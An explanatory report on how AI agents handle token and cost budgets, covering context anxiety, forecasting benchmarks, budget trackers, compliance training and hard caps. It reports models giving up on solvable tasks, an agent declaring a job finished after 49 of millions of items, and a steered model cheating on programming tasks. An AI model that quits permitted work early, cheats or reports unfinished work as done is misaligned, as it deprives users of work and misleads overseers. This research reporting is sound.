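A payment cap works even if the agent misjudges prices, because the bank or wallet refuses the charge. To finish a job within a token budget, an agent has to plan, which requires knowing how many tokens it has left and how many the rest of the work will take. Software can supply the first number, as Anthropic's task budgets do with a countdown, but the agent has to forecast the second. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 found that models got both numbers wrong.

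### Stopping with room to spare

Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (September 2025) described one such error. Cognition had to redesign its coding agent, Devin, because Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently from earlier models near the end of its context window, the most text a model can take in at once. A full window differs from a spent budget because software can shorten the conversation and let the agent continue, but in both cases the agent has to judge whether it has room to finish.

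When Sonnet 4.5 estimated that it was near the end of its context window, it took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete, even with plenty of room left. Cognition called this behaviour "context anxiety". The model consistently underestimated how many tokens remained, and its wrong estimates were very precise. It also ran fewer tools at once near the limit and wrote more notes to itself when the window was short, sometimes spending more tokens on summaries than on the problem.

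Cognition first told the model not to rush, and had to put the reminder at both the beginning and the end of the prompt. It got better results by switching on a version of the model with a window of 1 million tokens but capping use at 200,000, after which the model worked normally. The usable window was still 200,000 tokens, so the model had been rushing because of the apparent limit. The drawback is that an agent misinformed about its limit can't plan for the real one, and the surrounding software has to shorten the conversation in time.

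That report is now out of date. Anthropic saw the same behaviour in its own software for long coding jobs, where compaction did not fix it. Its engineers had to replace the agent with a fresh one and give it handover notes, which made each run slower and used more tokens. The behaviour largely disappeared with Claude Opus 4.5, so they removed the restarts. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* cites this as an example of how assumptions about a model's weaknesses become outdated.

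### Giving up on solvable puzzles

In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) measured how often models give up because a task looks too long. They used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 12 disks take at least 4,095. Six models attempted 270 puzzles, all of which fit within the models' output limits. A panel of language models read the reasoning and flagged statements that the task needed more tokens than were available.

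Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave up for this reason in 73% of its failed attempts, DeepSeek R1 in 66%, Kimi K2 Thinking in 42%, o4 Mini in 20%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 5%. Sonnet 4.5 hurried in Devin but rarely gave up here, perhaps because a puzzle takes one response and a Devin session can last for hours.

After each attempt, the team asked the model how many tokens its solution had required. Models that had expressed worry overestimated by about 24%, and the others underestimated by 19%. For the same model and puzzle difficulty, worry was associated with 15% lower accuracy and, when the model solved the puzzle, 54% more tokens. Because the question came after the attempt, the result shows that misjudging token use is associated with giving up, but not that it causes giving up. Training a model on correct solutions without such worry cut the behaviour by more than half, so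 at least part of it is habit.

### What newer models do near a full window

In November 2026, Devoto, Vem and colleagues at NVIDIA tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with context windows of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens in *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*. The models answered 90 questions about US federal finances and entered 22 data-science competitions. In one version, the software compacted the history when the window was 80% full. In the other, the model could compact it itself, and it had a live gauge of how full the window was and a warning near the limit.

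With a 64,000-token window, Opus 5.5 usually gave its answer and stopped at the first warning, while the other three models mostly compacted the history and carried on. The limit was real this time, but Opus could have made more room by compacting. It used the compaction tool in only 4% of tasks, against 42% to 53% for the others. At small window sizes, it scored lower when it managed its own history than when the software managed it.

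Devoto and colleagues use "context anxiety" for a different habit, compacting much earlier than necessary. They had told the models to consider compacting only once the window was 85% full. When they removed that instruction, Kimi typically first compacted a 128,000-token window when it was 29% full, instead of 84%. Opus, which had almost never compacted, began doing so at 16%. In windows of 128,000 tokens or more, Kimi and DeepSeek then scored about 8 points lower than when the software did the compacting. GPT and Opus showed no comparable loss.

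Early compaction can still save money, because a shorter history costs less to resend. In a 32,000-token window, Kimi read 41% fewer input tokens when it managed its own history and scored slightly higher (43% against 41%). The bill may fall by less than the token count, because each compaction loses some of the savings from caching. The researchers suggest that Kimi economises because its developers penalised overlong runs in training. With only 90 questions and 22 competitions, small differences in score could be due to chance.

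### A pattern inside the model

Interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a model, may explain the older behaviour. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion words, and The Transmitter reports that they found patterns for 171 concepts. The pattern for "desperate" became active when the model noted that it had used much of its budget, and its reasoning continued, "I need to be efficient."

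According to *Does Claude get desperate when it's running out of tokens?*, a newsletter article about the research, artificially strengthening this pattern made the model write broken code, take shortcuts and try to cheat on programming tasks. This is evidence that the pattern affects behaviour, at least when researchers amplify it, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary budget triggers the pattern or whether later models work the same way.

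The article describes an attempt to detect the effect from outside with 250 calls to Sonnet 4.5. When a hidden cap stopped each response at 250 tokens, 82% of the answers were cut off and only 56% counted as correct. When the prompt said that about 500 tokens remained, without enforcing that limit, every answer was correct, although the model planned less before writing code. The model had no sign of the hidden cap and couldn't react to it, so those failures show only what happens when software cuts an answer short, although the article takes them as support for the research. The stated budget is the relevant test, and it didn't make the answers less accurate on these small tasks.

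### How BAGEN tests an agent's forecasts

An agent may know exactly how much budget it has left and still misjudge how much it needs. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can forecast that need while they work. It distinguishes an internal budget, the tokens the model uses, from an external budget, the resources its actions use up, such as money, time or storage space.

Lin and colleagues run the test in two stages. First, the agent does the task without any budget cutting it short, and they record every turn and its cost. They then replay the record up to each turn except the last, tell the same model how much it has used so far and what the limit is, and ask how much more it will need. The correct answer at turn k is Rₖ = C − Cₖ, where C is the total cost of the run and Cₖ is the cost up to turn k. They separate the stages because forecasting also uses tokens, which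 would otherwise be counted in the cost of the task.

The model must answer with a lower and an upper bound, or with the word "impossible" if it expects the run to fail or exceed the budget. For runs that do succeed, the score of an interval is

score = 1 − (upper bound − lower bound) / Rₖ, if Rₖ lies inside the interval, and 0 otherwise.

The score can't fall below zero, and an answer of "impossible" on a successful run also scores zero. If the agent really needs another 1,000 tokens, the scores come out like this:

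| Forecast | Score |
|---|---|
| 950 to 1,050 tokens | 0.9 |
| 800 to 1,200 tokens | 0.6 |
| 500 to 1,500 tokens | 0 |
| 700 to 900 tokens | 0 |
| Impossible | 0 |

This rule penalizes forecasts that accurately reflect uncertainty. Bai and colleagues found twofold differences in cost between runs, so a model that forecasts 1,000 to 2,000 tokens might have the spread exactly right. It would still score zero if the recorded run needed 1,000 tokens, and only 0.5 if it needed 2,000. Lin and colleagues therefore also report the hit rate, the share of forecasts on successful runs whose interval contained the true figure, whatever its width.

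They measure the yes-or-no part of the forecast separately with the F1 score, which equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For failures, precision is the share of "impossible" answers that were right, and recall is the share of failing cases that the model called impossible.

The test covers four environments:

| Environment | Task | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Push two boxes onto targets in a grid puzzle | 2,500 tokens |
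| Search-R1 | Answer questions that need several searches | 3,500 tokens |
| SWE-bench | Fix reported faults in real software | Tokens, with a limit based on the median run |
| Warehouse | Run an electronics distributor for about five months | Money, time and storage space |

The warehouse simulation uses sales data from a real American company. The agent orders goods, ships them and borrows money, and a decision may take weeks to pay off. The agent's only goal is to end with as much cash as possible, so the researchers had to define success. They gave each recorded run a cash target and three limits, chosen so that half the runs met them.

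The five models were GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. Each completed 128 runs per environment, or 64 on SWE-bench. All ran with reasoning reduced or switched off, and several now have newer versions, so the results may understate what current models can do. Some samples are also small. Opus averaged 1.8 turns per Search-R1 task, so its 128 runs produced only about 100 forecasts.

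### Forecasts that are too low

In all 20 pairs of model and environment, the model underestimated the remaining cost more often than it overestimated it, from the early turns to the late ones. Gemini and Qwen were the most optimistic, and the two Claude models' estimates were the closest to the true cost. Gemini's intervals in the warehouse environment contained the true figure 50% of the time, the highest rate for any pair, while Qwen's intervals on Search-R1 never contained it.

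Models that underestimate how much budget they still need keep going too long, whereas Cognition saw Sonnet 4.5 underestimate how much it had left and stop too early. On runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their predictions turned sharply toward failure only in the last fifth of the run. On Search-R1, three of the five models never correctly flagged a failing run, though these runs were so short that the models had little time to notice.

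Forecasts did not always improve as the work progressed. Gemini's yes-or-no forecasts on Sokoban scored 21.9 points higher over all turns than on the first turn alone, measured by the average of the F1 scores for success and failure. Qwen's on SWE-bench scored 12.5 points lower. An operator therefore can't assume that an estimate made halfway through a job is more reliable than the first one.

Lin and colleagues also compared the models' warehouse forecasts with simple extrapolation. If an agent has spent $200,000 in 4 of 11 turns, extrapolation assumes it will keep spending $50,000 a turn and need another $350,000. The models usually beat this method when forecasting storage space, especially early on. When forecasting money, extrapolation, which software can do for free, was often just as good.

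### Whether better agents make better forecasts

Lin and colleagues base their claim that forecasting is separate from skill at the task partly on a weak correlation of about 0.35. But they report this figure for three different comparisons. They give it for task success and the hit rate in the introduction, for task success and the yes-or-no forecast in a later passage, and for the hit rate and the yes-or-no forecast in another.

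Only the last description fits their results table, where the hit rate and the yes-or-no forecast correlate at 0.33 across all 20 pairs. Task success correlates at 0.44 with the hit rate and at 0.45 with the yes-or-no forecast, but across just 15 pairs, because the warehouse has no success rate of its own. With so few pairs, either true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about zero to 0.8.

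The figure of 0.35 shows that a model can be good at judging whether it will finish but poor at judging the cost. Gemini on Sokoban is the clearest example, with the best yes-or-no forecasts of the five models but the lowest hit rate, 8.8%. Stronger agents seem to forecast somewhat better, but not reliably. On Search-R1, Opus solved the most tasks, 76% against Sonnet's 71%, but its intervals contained the true cost only 23% of the time, against 37% for Sonnet's.

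### Stopping runs that look hopeless

Even late warnings can save money. Lin and colleagues calculated what would happen if software ended each run as soon as the model answered "impossible". Depending on the model, this would save between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs and lower the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The averages hide large differences between environments:

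| Environment | Tokens saved on failed runs, by model | False alarms per model |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0% to 19% | 0 or 1 |
| Sokoban | 11% to 48% | 0 to 7 |
| SWE-bench | 7% to 51% | 0 |
| Warehouse | 42% to 91% | 50 to 189 |

For software faults, the method looks safe, since no model raised a false alarm in 512 forecasts. In the warehouse, GPT-5.2 Instant saved 91% of the tokens on failed runs but raised 176 false alarms. These came from ten forecasts on each of 64 runs that could succeed, so at least 18 of those runs had a false alarm. Stopping every run with a false alarm would have cut the success rate from 50% to 36% or less.

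Lin and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 13.8% for this case. They define the rate as a share of forecasts on successful runs but divide by all 1,279 forecasts, including those from failed runs. The rate is more than 27% when divided by only the roughly 640 forecasts from runs that could succeed. The savings also leave out the cost of asking for a forecast at every turn, which the operator would pay on successful runs too.

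A false alarm does less harm if the software pauses the agent instead of ending the run. With a pause like the one in Anthropic's session budgets, a person could review the work and let the agent continue. This suits long, expensive jobs better than runs that cost a few cents, where the person's time would cost more than the tokens.

### Training a model to forecast

Lin and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make these forecasts on a simpler version of Sokoban. Before training, the model was right 25.5% of the time about whether a run would succeed, on a test split evenly between possible and impossible cases. Training it on correct answers raised this to about 90%. Rewarding it for good forecasts without first training it on correct answers failed, because it learned to answer "impossible" every time.

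Predicting the amount was harder. The share of intervals that contained the true cost rose from 10.5% to 47% after both kinds of training, and the middle of the interval was typically 28% off. The paper describes 47% as peak coverage, but its table contains higher figures. A version trained to give very wide intervals covered the true cost 97% of the time, but its typical error of 183% would make it useless for setting a budget.

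The 47% also applies to only one puzzle. The same model reached 57% on Search-R1 and 79% in the warehouse, while on SWE-bench none of its intervals contained the true cost. Models trained on one task and tested on another kept only 17% to 36% of their score. A company that wanted such forecasts for its agents would probably have to train on records of its own work.

### Running out with the balance in view

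BAGEN tests forecasts made from recorded runs, so a bad forecast has no consequences for the agent. *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, October 2026) gave agents a real budget and ended the run when they used it up. Each agent had to process between 2.6 and 5.6 million items, for example by extracting a detail from each product listing. It had ten hours and 5 million tokens, with output tokens counting double and cached tokens counting as a tenth. Even for the smallest workload, that is less than two tokens per item, so the agent couldn't pass each item to a large model and had to write a program or train a small model instead.

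The agents could check their remaining time and tokens whenever they wanted, and their instructions said the run would stop when either ran out. Ten models each attempted three tasks twice, making 60 runs. The software stopped 21 of these runs because the agent had used up its tokens, and in eight of the 21 the agent had not delivered the required file. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for four of the eight.

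In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned that it should keep "an eye on the budget", then launched a script that sent thousands of items to the model one after another, and the budget soon ran out. An agent can check its balance before it starts a script, but the script then keeps using tokens without the agent checking. A rough estimate beforehand would have helped. In the team's own comparison method, a different model labelled 12,765 items of this kind using 5 million tokens, or about 390 tokens each. At that rate, 5,000 labels would use nearly 2 million tokens. The agent could also have given the script its own limit.

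Sonthalia and colleagues then repeated the 21 runs without the cut-off, but still told the agents about the budget. Some results improved greatly. On detecting AI-written text, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect answer scores 1, Opus 5's average rose from 0.713 to 0.929. One of its two original runs had already scored 0.925, so the other must have scored about 0.5, which is what an agent gets for delivering nothing. The agent could have avoided much of that loss by saving a rough set of answers early in the run. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 0.5 to 0.8 on the same task and more than doubled its score on product listings.

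The cut-off was not the main problem for most agents. Before the change, 48 of the 60 runs scored clearly below what the same model achieves when it answers items one at a time, and 47 did afterwards. Each model had only two runs per task, so some of the individual gains may be luck. The comparison covers quality but does not show whether a slightly larger budget would have been enough.

The other 39 runs ended because the agent declared the work finished, sometimes far too soon. In one, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened a file of about 2.6 million items, and the tool displayed the first 49 lines with a warning that there were more. The agent answered those 49 and stopped after using about 1% of its budget, with 4.95 million tokens left, so no spending limit would have caught the mistake.

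## Showing agents their budget and training them to keep to it

The agents in those tests saw their remaining budget only if they chose to look it up. An operator can instead show the model its remaining budget at every turn, or train the model to respond to that information. Both methods help agents do more with a given budget, but neither replaces a hard cap.

### A running count of tool calls

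Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, gave web-search agents separate allowances for searches and page visits. Software ended the run when either allowance ran out.

Budget Tracker adds text to the prompt and needs no training. On the first turn, it gives the model advice for four levels of remaining budget. With at least 70% left, the advice is to run three to five varied searches at once and open two or three pages, and with 10% to 30% left, it is to run one focused search and open at most one page. After every tool result, the tracker also shows how much of each allowance the agent has used and how much remains. Anthropic's countdown gives similar updates for tokens, without the advice.

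A larger tool-call budget alone improved accuracy only slightly in a test by Liu and colleagues. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 hard web-research questions, using ReAct, a standard design in which the agent alternates reasoning with tool calls. With 30 searches and 30 page visits allowed, the agent answered 10.5% of questions correctly and ran 13.8 searches on average. With 100 of each, it answered 12.6% correctly and ran 14.2 searches. No question used up the larger budget, so raising it further could not have helped. The agent stopped because it concluded that its answer was good enough or that it was stuck.

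With the tracker and the same limit of 100, the score rose to 14.6%. Across three models and three sets of questions, the tracker raised all nine scores, by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points. Some of these gains are no larger than the variation between repeated runs, but all nine scores would be unlikely to rise by chance.

The tracker helped more when the limit was tight. Costs below are averages per task and include both tokens and tool fees.

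| Task and limit | Model | Score without tracker | Score with tracker | Cost without | Cost with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web research, 10 searches and 10 page visits | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3% | 12.8% | 5.2¢ | 6.8¢ |
| Customer service, 10 tool calls | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.8% | 55.5% | 2.64¢ | 2.72¢ |
| Software faults, 50 tool calls | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 36.8% | 55.4% | 18.50¢ | 18.88¢ |
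| Software faults, 70 tool calls | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 63.0% | 70.0% | 21.59¢ | 23.31¢ |

The largest gain came on software faults with a limit of 50 calls. Without the tracker, the agent used 46 calls on average, so the limit probably ended many runs before the agent had finished its fix. With the tracker, the agent could tell when it was nearing the limit, though the number of calls and the cost hardly changed.

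Liu and colleagues emphasise a different comparison, in which the tracker with a limit of 10 matched ReAct with a limit of 100 (12.8% against 12.6%) at 31% lower cost. The tenfold difference in limits makes the saving look larger than it was, because ReAct ran only 14 searches under the larger limit. Compared with ReAct at the same limit of 10, the tracker raised the cost by 31%, and the agent got better results partly by using more of its allowance.

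### Planning and checking against the balance

Liu and colleagues then built a fuller method, BATS, in which the agent decides what to do next based on its remaining budget. The agent first sorts the clues in a question into broad ones, which can produce candidate answers, and narrow ones, which can confirm or rule out those answers. It keeps a checklist of steps, including failed ones, so it doesn't repeat them.

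When the agent proposes an answer, the model checks it against each requirement in the question. If the answer passes, the agent records it and starts a new attempt with the remaining budget. If some requirements are still unconfirmed, the agent continues on the same path if enough budget remains. It abandons the path if the evidence contradicts the answer or the budget is too low, and carries a summary of the failed attempt into the next one. When the budget runs out, a model chooses among the answers that passed.

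With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a limit of 100 calls to each tool, BATS correctly answered 24.6% of BrowseComp questions, against 12.6% for ReAct. It cost about $1.10 per question, roughly eleven times ReAct's 9.9 cents, largely because BATS keeps starting new attempts until its budget is nearly gone. When it stopped at the first answer that passed its check, it scored 18.7%.

A fairer baseline is to spend extra money on the ordinary agent too, by running it several times and taking the most common answer. On a set of Chinese web-research questions, BATS with early stopping scored about 37% at $0.23 per question, while the repeated runs cost more than $0.50 per question for a similar score.

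The limit on tool calls did little to control these costs. Liu and colleagues priced each call at a tenth of a cent, so the roughly 100 calls that BATS made per question cost about 10 cents. Tokens, which the limit didn't count, cost about another dollar.

### Training on budgets that change

Liu and colleagues left the model unchanged. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained 4-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, an open model, to keep to a budget that varies from task to task.

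Lamb and colleagues did most of the training in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web apps that the agent operates by writing Python code. They trained separate agents to budget steps, app calls, and generated tokens. They also trained agents on BabyAI, a grid puzzle with a limit on turns.

For each training task, the software picks one of six budgets at random, such as 10, 15, 18, 22, 25 or 29 steps for the 9-billion-parameter agent. It puts the budget in the prompt and reports what remains after every turn. The agent attempts the task eight times with that budget. The software scores each attempt and adjusts the model to make those that scored above the group's average more likely.

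In ordinary training, the score R is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise, whatever it spends. Lamb and colleagues compared ten rules that take the budget into account. The one with the best average result, called Dual, is

score = R − 0.5 × overrun − price

Here the overrun is the amount spent beyond the budget as a fraction of the budget, capped at 1. The penalty weight applies only to attempts that exceed the budget. It starts at zero, and the software raises it when more than 5% of attempts at that budget overspend and lowers it when fewer do. The weight can't exceed 0.5, so an attempt that succeeds but overspends never scores below one that fails within the budget.

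Three other rules show the range of possibilities. Gate gives no credit for a success that exceeds the budget. Gate-Neg gives −1 to any attempt that exceeds it. Sigmoid-Gate subtracts a penalty that grows smoothly from zero as the overrun grows. With a budget of 20 steps, the rules score the same attempts like this:

| Attempt | Gate | Gate-Neg | Sigmoid-Gate | Dual, at its highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
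| Succeeds in 18 steps | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Succeeds in 22 steps | 0 | −1 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Succeeds in 40 steps | 0 | −1 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Fails in 18 steps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fails in 22 steps | 0 | −1 | −0.10 | −0.55 |

The differences matter most when the budget is very tight. If all eight attempts overspend, Gate scores them all 0, so no attempt is above average and the model learns nothing from the group. Dual still ranks an attempt that took 22 steps above one that took 30.

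### What the training changed

Telling an untrained model its budget achieved little. With 36 steps allowed, more than any budget used in training, the larger untrained model completed only 37% of AppWorld tasks within the budget, and the smaller one 19%. With token budgets, the larger model stayed within the limit in fewer than half of its runs. In these tests, the researchers stated the budget but did not enforce it, so that they could see how often agents exceeded it.

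Ordinary training on task success helped somewhat, but the agents still overspent often. The better budget rules improved both success within the budget and compliance, meaning the share of runs that end within the budget whether or not they succeed. Lamb and colleagues report that no rule produced perfect compliance at every budget. The gains also appeared at budgets the agents had not seen in training. Agents trained on step budgets in AppWorld kept most of the improvement on 3,116 personal-assistant tasks from another benchmark.

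Lamb and colleagues measured how far each rule fell short of the best rule at every budget. The average gap in success within the budget was 2.9 percentage points for Dual, 3.3 for Gate, 3.8 for Sigmoid-Gate and 6.0 for Gate-Neg. Gate-Neg generally produced the best compliance, perhaps because its agents became too cautious near the limit to finish some tasks. The order of the top three is uncertain because most results come from a single training run, and when the researchers repeated the training with one of the weaker rules, its success rates varied by about ten points.

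Developers of commercial models already use penalties like these. The Gate-Neg rule comes from the training of Kimi K3, which fits Devoto and colleagues' explanation for Kimi's early compaction.

Stopping every training attempt at its limit worked worse than Gate, which lets an attempt continue past the limit but gives it no credit. The average gap was 7.6 points with hard stops and 3.3 with Gate. An agent that never overspends in training can't learn from the consequences, so a developer who trains agents only behind a hard cap may get agents that depend on it.

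The trained agents also learned to make more app calls in each step, since the budget counted only steps. With 10 steps allowed, they made about 1.9 calls per step, while agents trained only on task success made about one. The prompt had advised all of them to combine calls, but only the budget-trained agents did so more as the budget tightened. Combining calls is a sensible way to save steps, but it doesn't reduce the number of calls, and the budget didn't count reasoning tokens either. A company that wants to limit spending would therefore have to train agents with a dollar budget, which Lamb and colleagues leave to future work.

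### Rationing an expensive model

An agent can also save money by using a cheap model for most steps and an expensive one for the hard ones. In *Budget-Aware Agentic Routing via Boundary-Guided Training*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to choose at every step between GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1, which costs five times as much per token.

The router's training began with five runs of each task by each model alone. These runs showed which tasks the cheap model could handle, which needed the expensive one, and which neither could solve. Tasks that needed the expensive model were run 20 more times each with different mixtures of the two models, and the cheapest successful run of each became an example for the router. Reinforcement learning then rewarded success, with a bonus on hard tasks, and subtracted a penalty for cost.

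In these tests, the agent could call GPT-4.1 at most 5, 10 or 15 times per task. Without a cap, an agent that used only GPT-4.1 made about 19 to 25 calls. The router's prompt showed how many calls remained. Once none remained, the software used GPT-4.1 mini for every later step, which enforced the cap without ending the run.

The simplest baseline used GPT-4.1 until the budget ran out. The table compares it with two versions of the router, one trained with a heavy penalty for cost and the other with a light one. ALFWorld consists of simulated household tasks, and SciWorld of simulated science experiments. The figures are success rates, except on SciWorld, where they are average scores out of 100.

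| Tasks and cap on GPT-4.1 calls | GPT-4.1 first | Router, heavy penalty | Router, light penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 5 calls | 49.5 | 54.2 | 48.0 |
| ALFWorld, 15 calls | 54.5 | 55.5 | 60.0 |
| SciWorld, 5 calls | 44.7 | 50.4 | 45.5 |
| SciWorld, 15 calls | 52.5 | 54.5 | 59.5 |
| AppWorld, 5 calls | 59.5 | 64.2 | 59.0 |
| AppWorld, 15 calls | 65.5 | 65.0 | 66.5 |

GPT-4.1 mini alone scored 40.0, 43.5 and 53.0 on the three sets, and GPT-4.1 alone with no cap scored 63.5, 65.4 and 66.7. The better router beat the simple baseline by about 5 to 7 points on ALFWorld and SciWorld. On AppWorld, it beat the baseline by almost 5 points with 5 calls but only 1 point with 15.

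But the better router depended on the cap. The one with the heavy penalty used only 45% to 60% of a 15-call allowance, and the one with the light penalty used a 5-call allowance too freely. Both routers' prompts included the number of calls remaining, but Zhang and colleagues had not trained them on a changing budget, and they conclude that future routers need such training. GPT-5, used as a router without special training, came within 2 points of the best router at 15 calls on all three sets. That test left out the cost of using GPT-5, which would make it a poor choice in practice.

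The cap also doesn't limit the total bill, because it doesn't count calls to the cheap model. On some tasks GPT-4.1 mini cost more than GPT-4.1 because the smaller model got stuck in loops or wrote long, wrong answers. A limit of 30 or 40 steps, depending on the task set, kept such runs from continuing indefinitely.

### What learned compliance is worth as a guarantee

Software enforced the call limits in the tests by Liu and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, so the results don't show whether the models would have kept to those limits unaided. Violations were common when researchers only stated the budget. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini broke its budget in 32.8% of tasks despite explicit feedback on the cost of its tools. The optimism that Lin and colleagues found may be part of the cause.

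Training reduces violations, but the target Lamb and colleagues set for Dual still allows 5% of runs to overspend. At that rate, a company running 1,000 tasks a day would average 50 overruns daily. If overruns were independent, the chance of 100 tasks in a row staying within budget would be 0.6%.

Whether this matters depends on the size of the overruns. If each task has a $1 budget and the 50 overruns average 20%, they add only $10 a day, which most companies would accept. But the average doesn't show how expensive the worst run was, and the training doesn't limit how much one run can spend. The weekend loop described earlier cost $3,600 and would count as a single violation.

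Dual may also miss its 5% target, because it stops raising its penalty at 0.5 even if agents still overspend more often than the target allows. Lamb and colleagues therefore don't claim that training is guaranteed to reach the target, and they conclude that a strict budget still needs a cutoff.

The target also averages over tasks. If 5% of a company's jobs were unusually long, such as reconciling its largest accounts, an agent could overspend on every one of them and still meet the target. An operator would notice only by measuring violations separately for each kind of job.

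Perfect test results wouldn't prove that an agent will always keep to its budget either. Lamb and colleagues ran 672 attempts at each AppWorld budget. If none had overspent, the true rate of overspending could still be as high as about 0.45%, at the 95% confidence level. The real uncertainty would be greater, because the 672 attempts were four tries at each of only 168 tasks. The estimate also assumes that future tasks resemble the test tasks, which fails if someone plants text that manipulates the agent into spending more.

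A hard cap works whether or not the agent has learned to keep to its budget, so the operator should use it to set the maximum and rely on training to get more work done below it. The limit shown to the agent can be lower than the cap. For example, an operator could tell a trained agent that it has 20 steps and cut it off at 24, so that a run that goes 10% over can still finish. The operator then has to budget for 24 steps, because the software enforces only that limit.

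## What a fixed budget lets an agent achieve

A hard cap limits what an agent can do as well as what it can spend, because the agent has to stop when its budget runs out. A cap might also work as a safety measure, since an agent with only $10 may not be able to do much damage. Researchers who ran the same tests at several budgets found that extra money helps a great deal with some kinds of work and hardly at all with others.

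### Open mathematical problems at $300 each

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave agents 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that no one had settled by August 2026. Each agent had to prove or disprove them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof. It had one attempt per problem, which ended after $300 of spending or 72 hours of work.

Of the five models tested, only a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved any problems. It solved two, for $218 and $247. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave it further attempts, some with larger budgets or a different setup, and the total rose to five. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000.

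| Problem | Attempts that solved it | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The three additional solutions each cost more than $300, so the original limit kept them out of reach. For most of the other problems, more money made no difference. Astra tried 56 of them two to five times each, for a total of 172 attempts including the main test, and solved none.

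Costs also varied a lot on the same problem. Two of the six solutions to problem 74 cost less than $100, so a $100 cap would have stopped the other four. But a user could try again, and if each $100 attempt has a one-in-three chance of success, three attempts have about a 70% chance of at least one success. A cap on each attempt limits what an agent achieves only if something also limits the number of attempts.

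A pricing mistake loosened the cap in the main test. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software used those of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's real prices were about twice as high, and attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had spent $545 to $572. Astra disproved conjecture 1 in another attempt, but Adamczewski and Bloom left that result out of the score because its true cost was $405. If a company had relied on the cap to keep an agent's abilities within tested bounds, the same mistake would have let the agent exceed them.

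Their figure of roughly $20,000 for the main test also seems to assume $300 per attempt, but at least 65 attempts spent $545 or more each, which comes to over $35,000.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. OpenAI solved many of them in a single release of more than 700 proofs. Epoch's $300 limit did not apply to outside solvers, and the score of two out of 68 poorly predicted how many they would solve within two months.

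### Accounting tasks at $1 to $50

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested budgets more systematically. Its 160 tasks, such as reconciling accounts and posting invoices, take place in ten simulated companies. The score is the share of an expert's grading criteria that the answer meets, averaged over three runs.

They set budgets of $1, $5, $10 and $50 per task and converted each into a token allowance. If p is the price of a million input tokens and c the price of a million output tokens, a budget of B dollars buys

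tokens = B × 1,000,000 / (0.9p + 0.1c)

The formula assumes that 90% of the tokens are input. Claude Fable 5 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so its average price is $14 per million and $1 buys about 71,000 tokens. The allowance depends on this mix, and if a fifth of the tokens were output, the same number would cost $1.29. Caching would make them cheaper.

The agent sees its token allowance at the start and its updated balance at every step. When the tokens run out, the software gives it one more turn to submit an answer. Every model attempted the same tasks at every budget, so the researchers could compare results on the same task across budgets.

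| Model | Tokens for $1 | Gain in score from $1 to $50, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 71,420 | 43.4 | 39.1 to 47.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74,070 | 12.3 | 9.2 to 15.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 185,180 | 9.1 | 6.5 to 11.8 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 645,160 | 4.7 | 2.3 to 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | 208,330 | 2.8 | −0.2 to 5.9 |

Fable gained the most because $1 bought it so little. It scored 11.8% at that budget, with zero on 39% of tasks, and 30 of the 43 points it gained came from raising the budget from $1 to $5. Meta's Muse Spark scored 47.2% at $1 because the same dollar bought it nine times as many tokens. At the $50 cap, Fable spent an average of $32.36 per task and Muse Spark $5.25, yet their scores were within four points of each other. The same dollar cap can therefore lower one model's score much more than another's.

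Within a single budget, however, higher spending goes with lower scores. At the $5 cap, Fable's score was about 10 points lower for every extra dollar it spent on a task. Benchek and colleagues call these slopes associations because they chose the cap but not how much of it the model spent on each task. Hard tasks probably use more tokens and still get lower scores, though the experiment can't confirm this. An operator who looked only at spending records might conclude that higher spending makes the agent worse and cut a budget that was helping.

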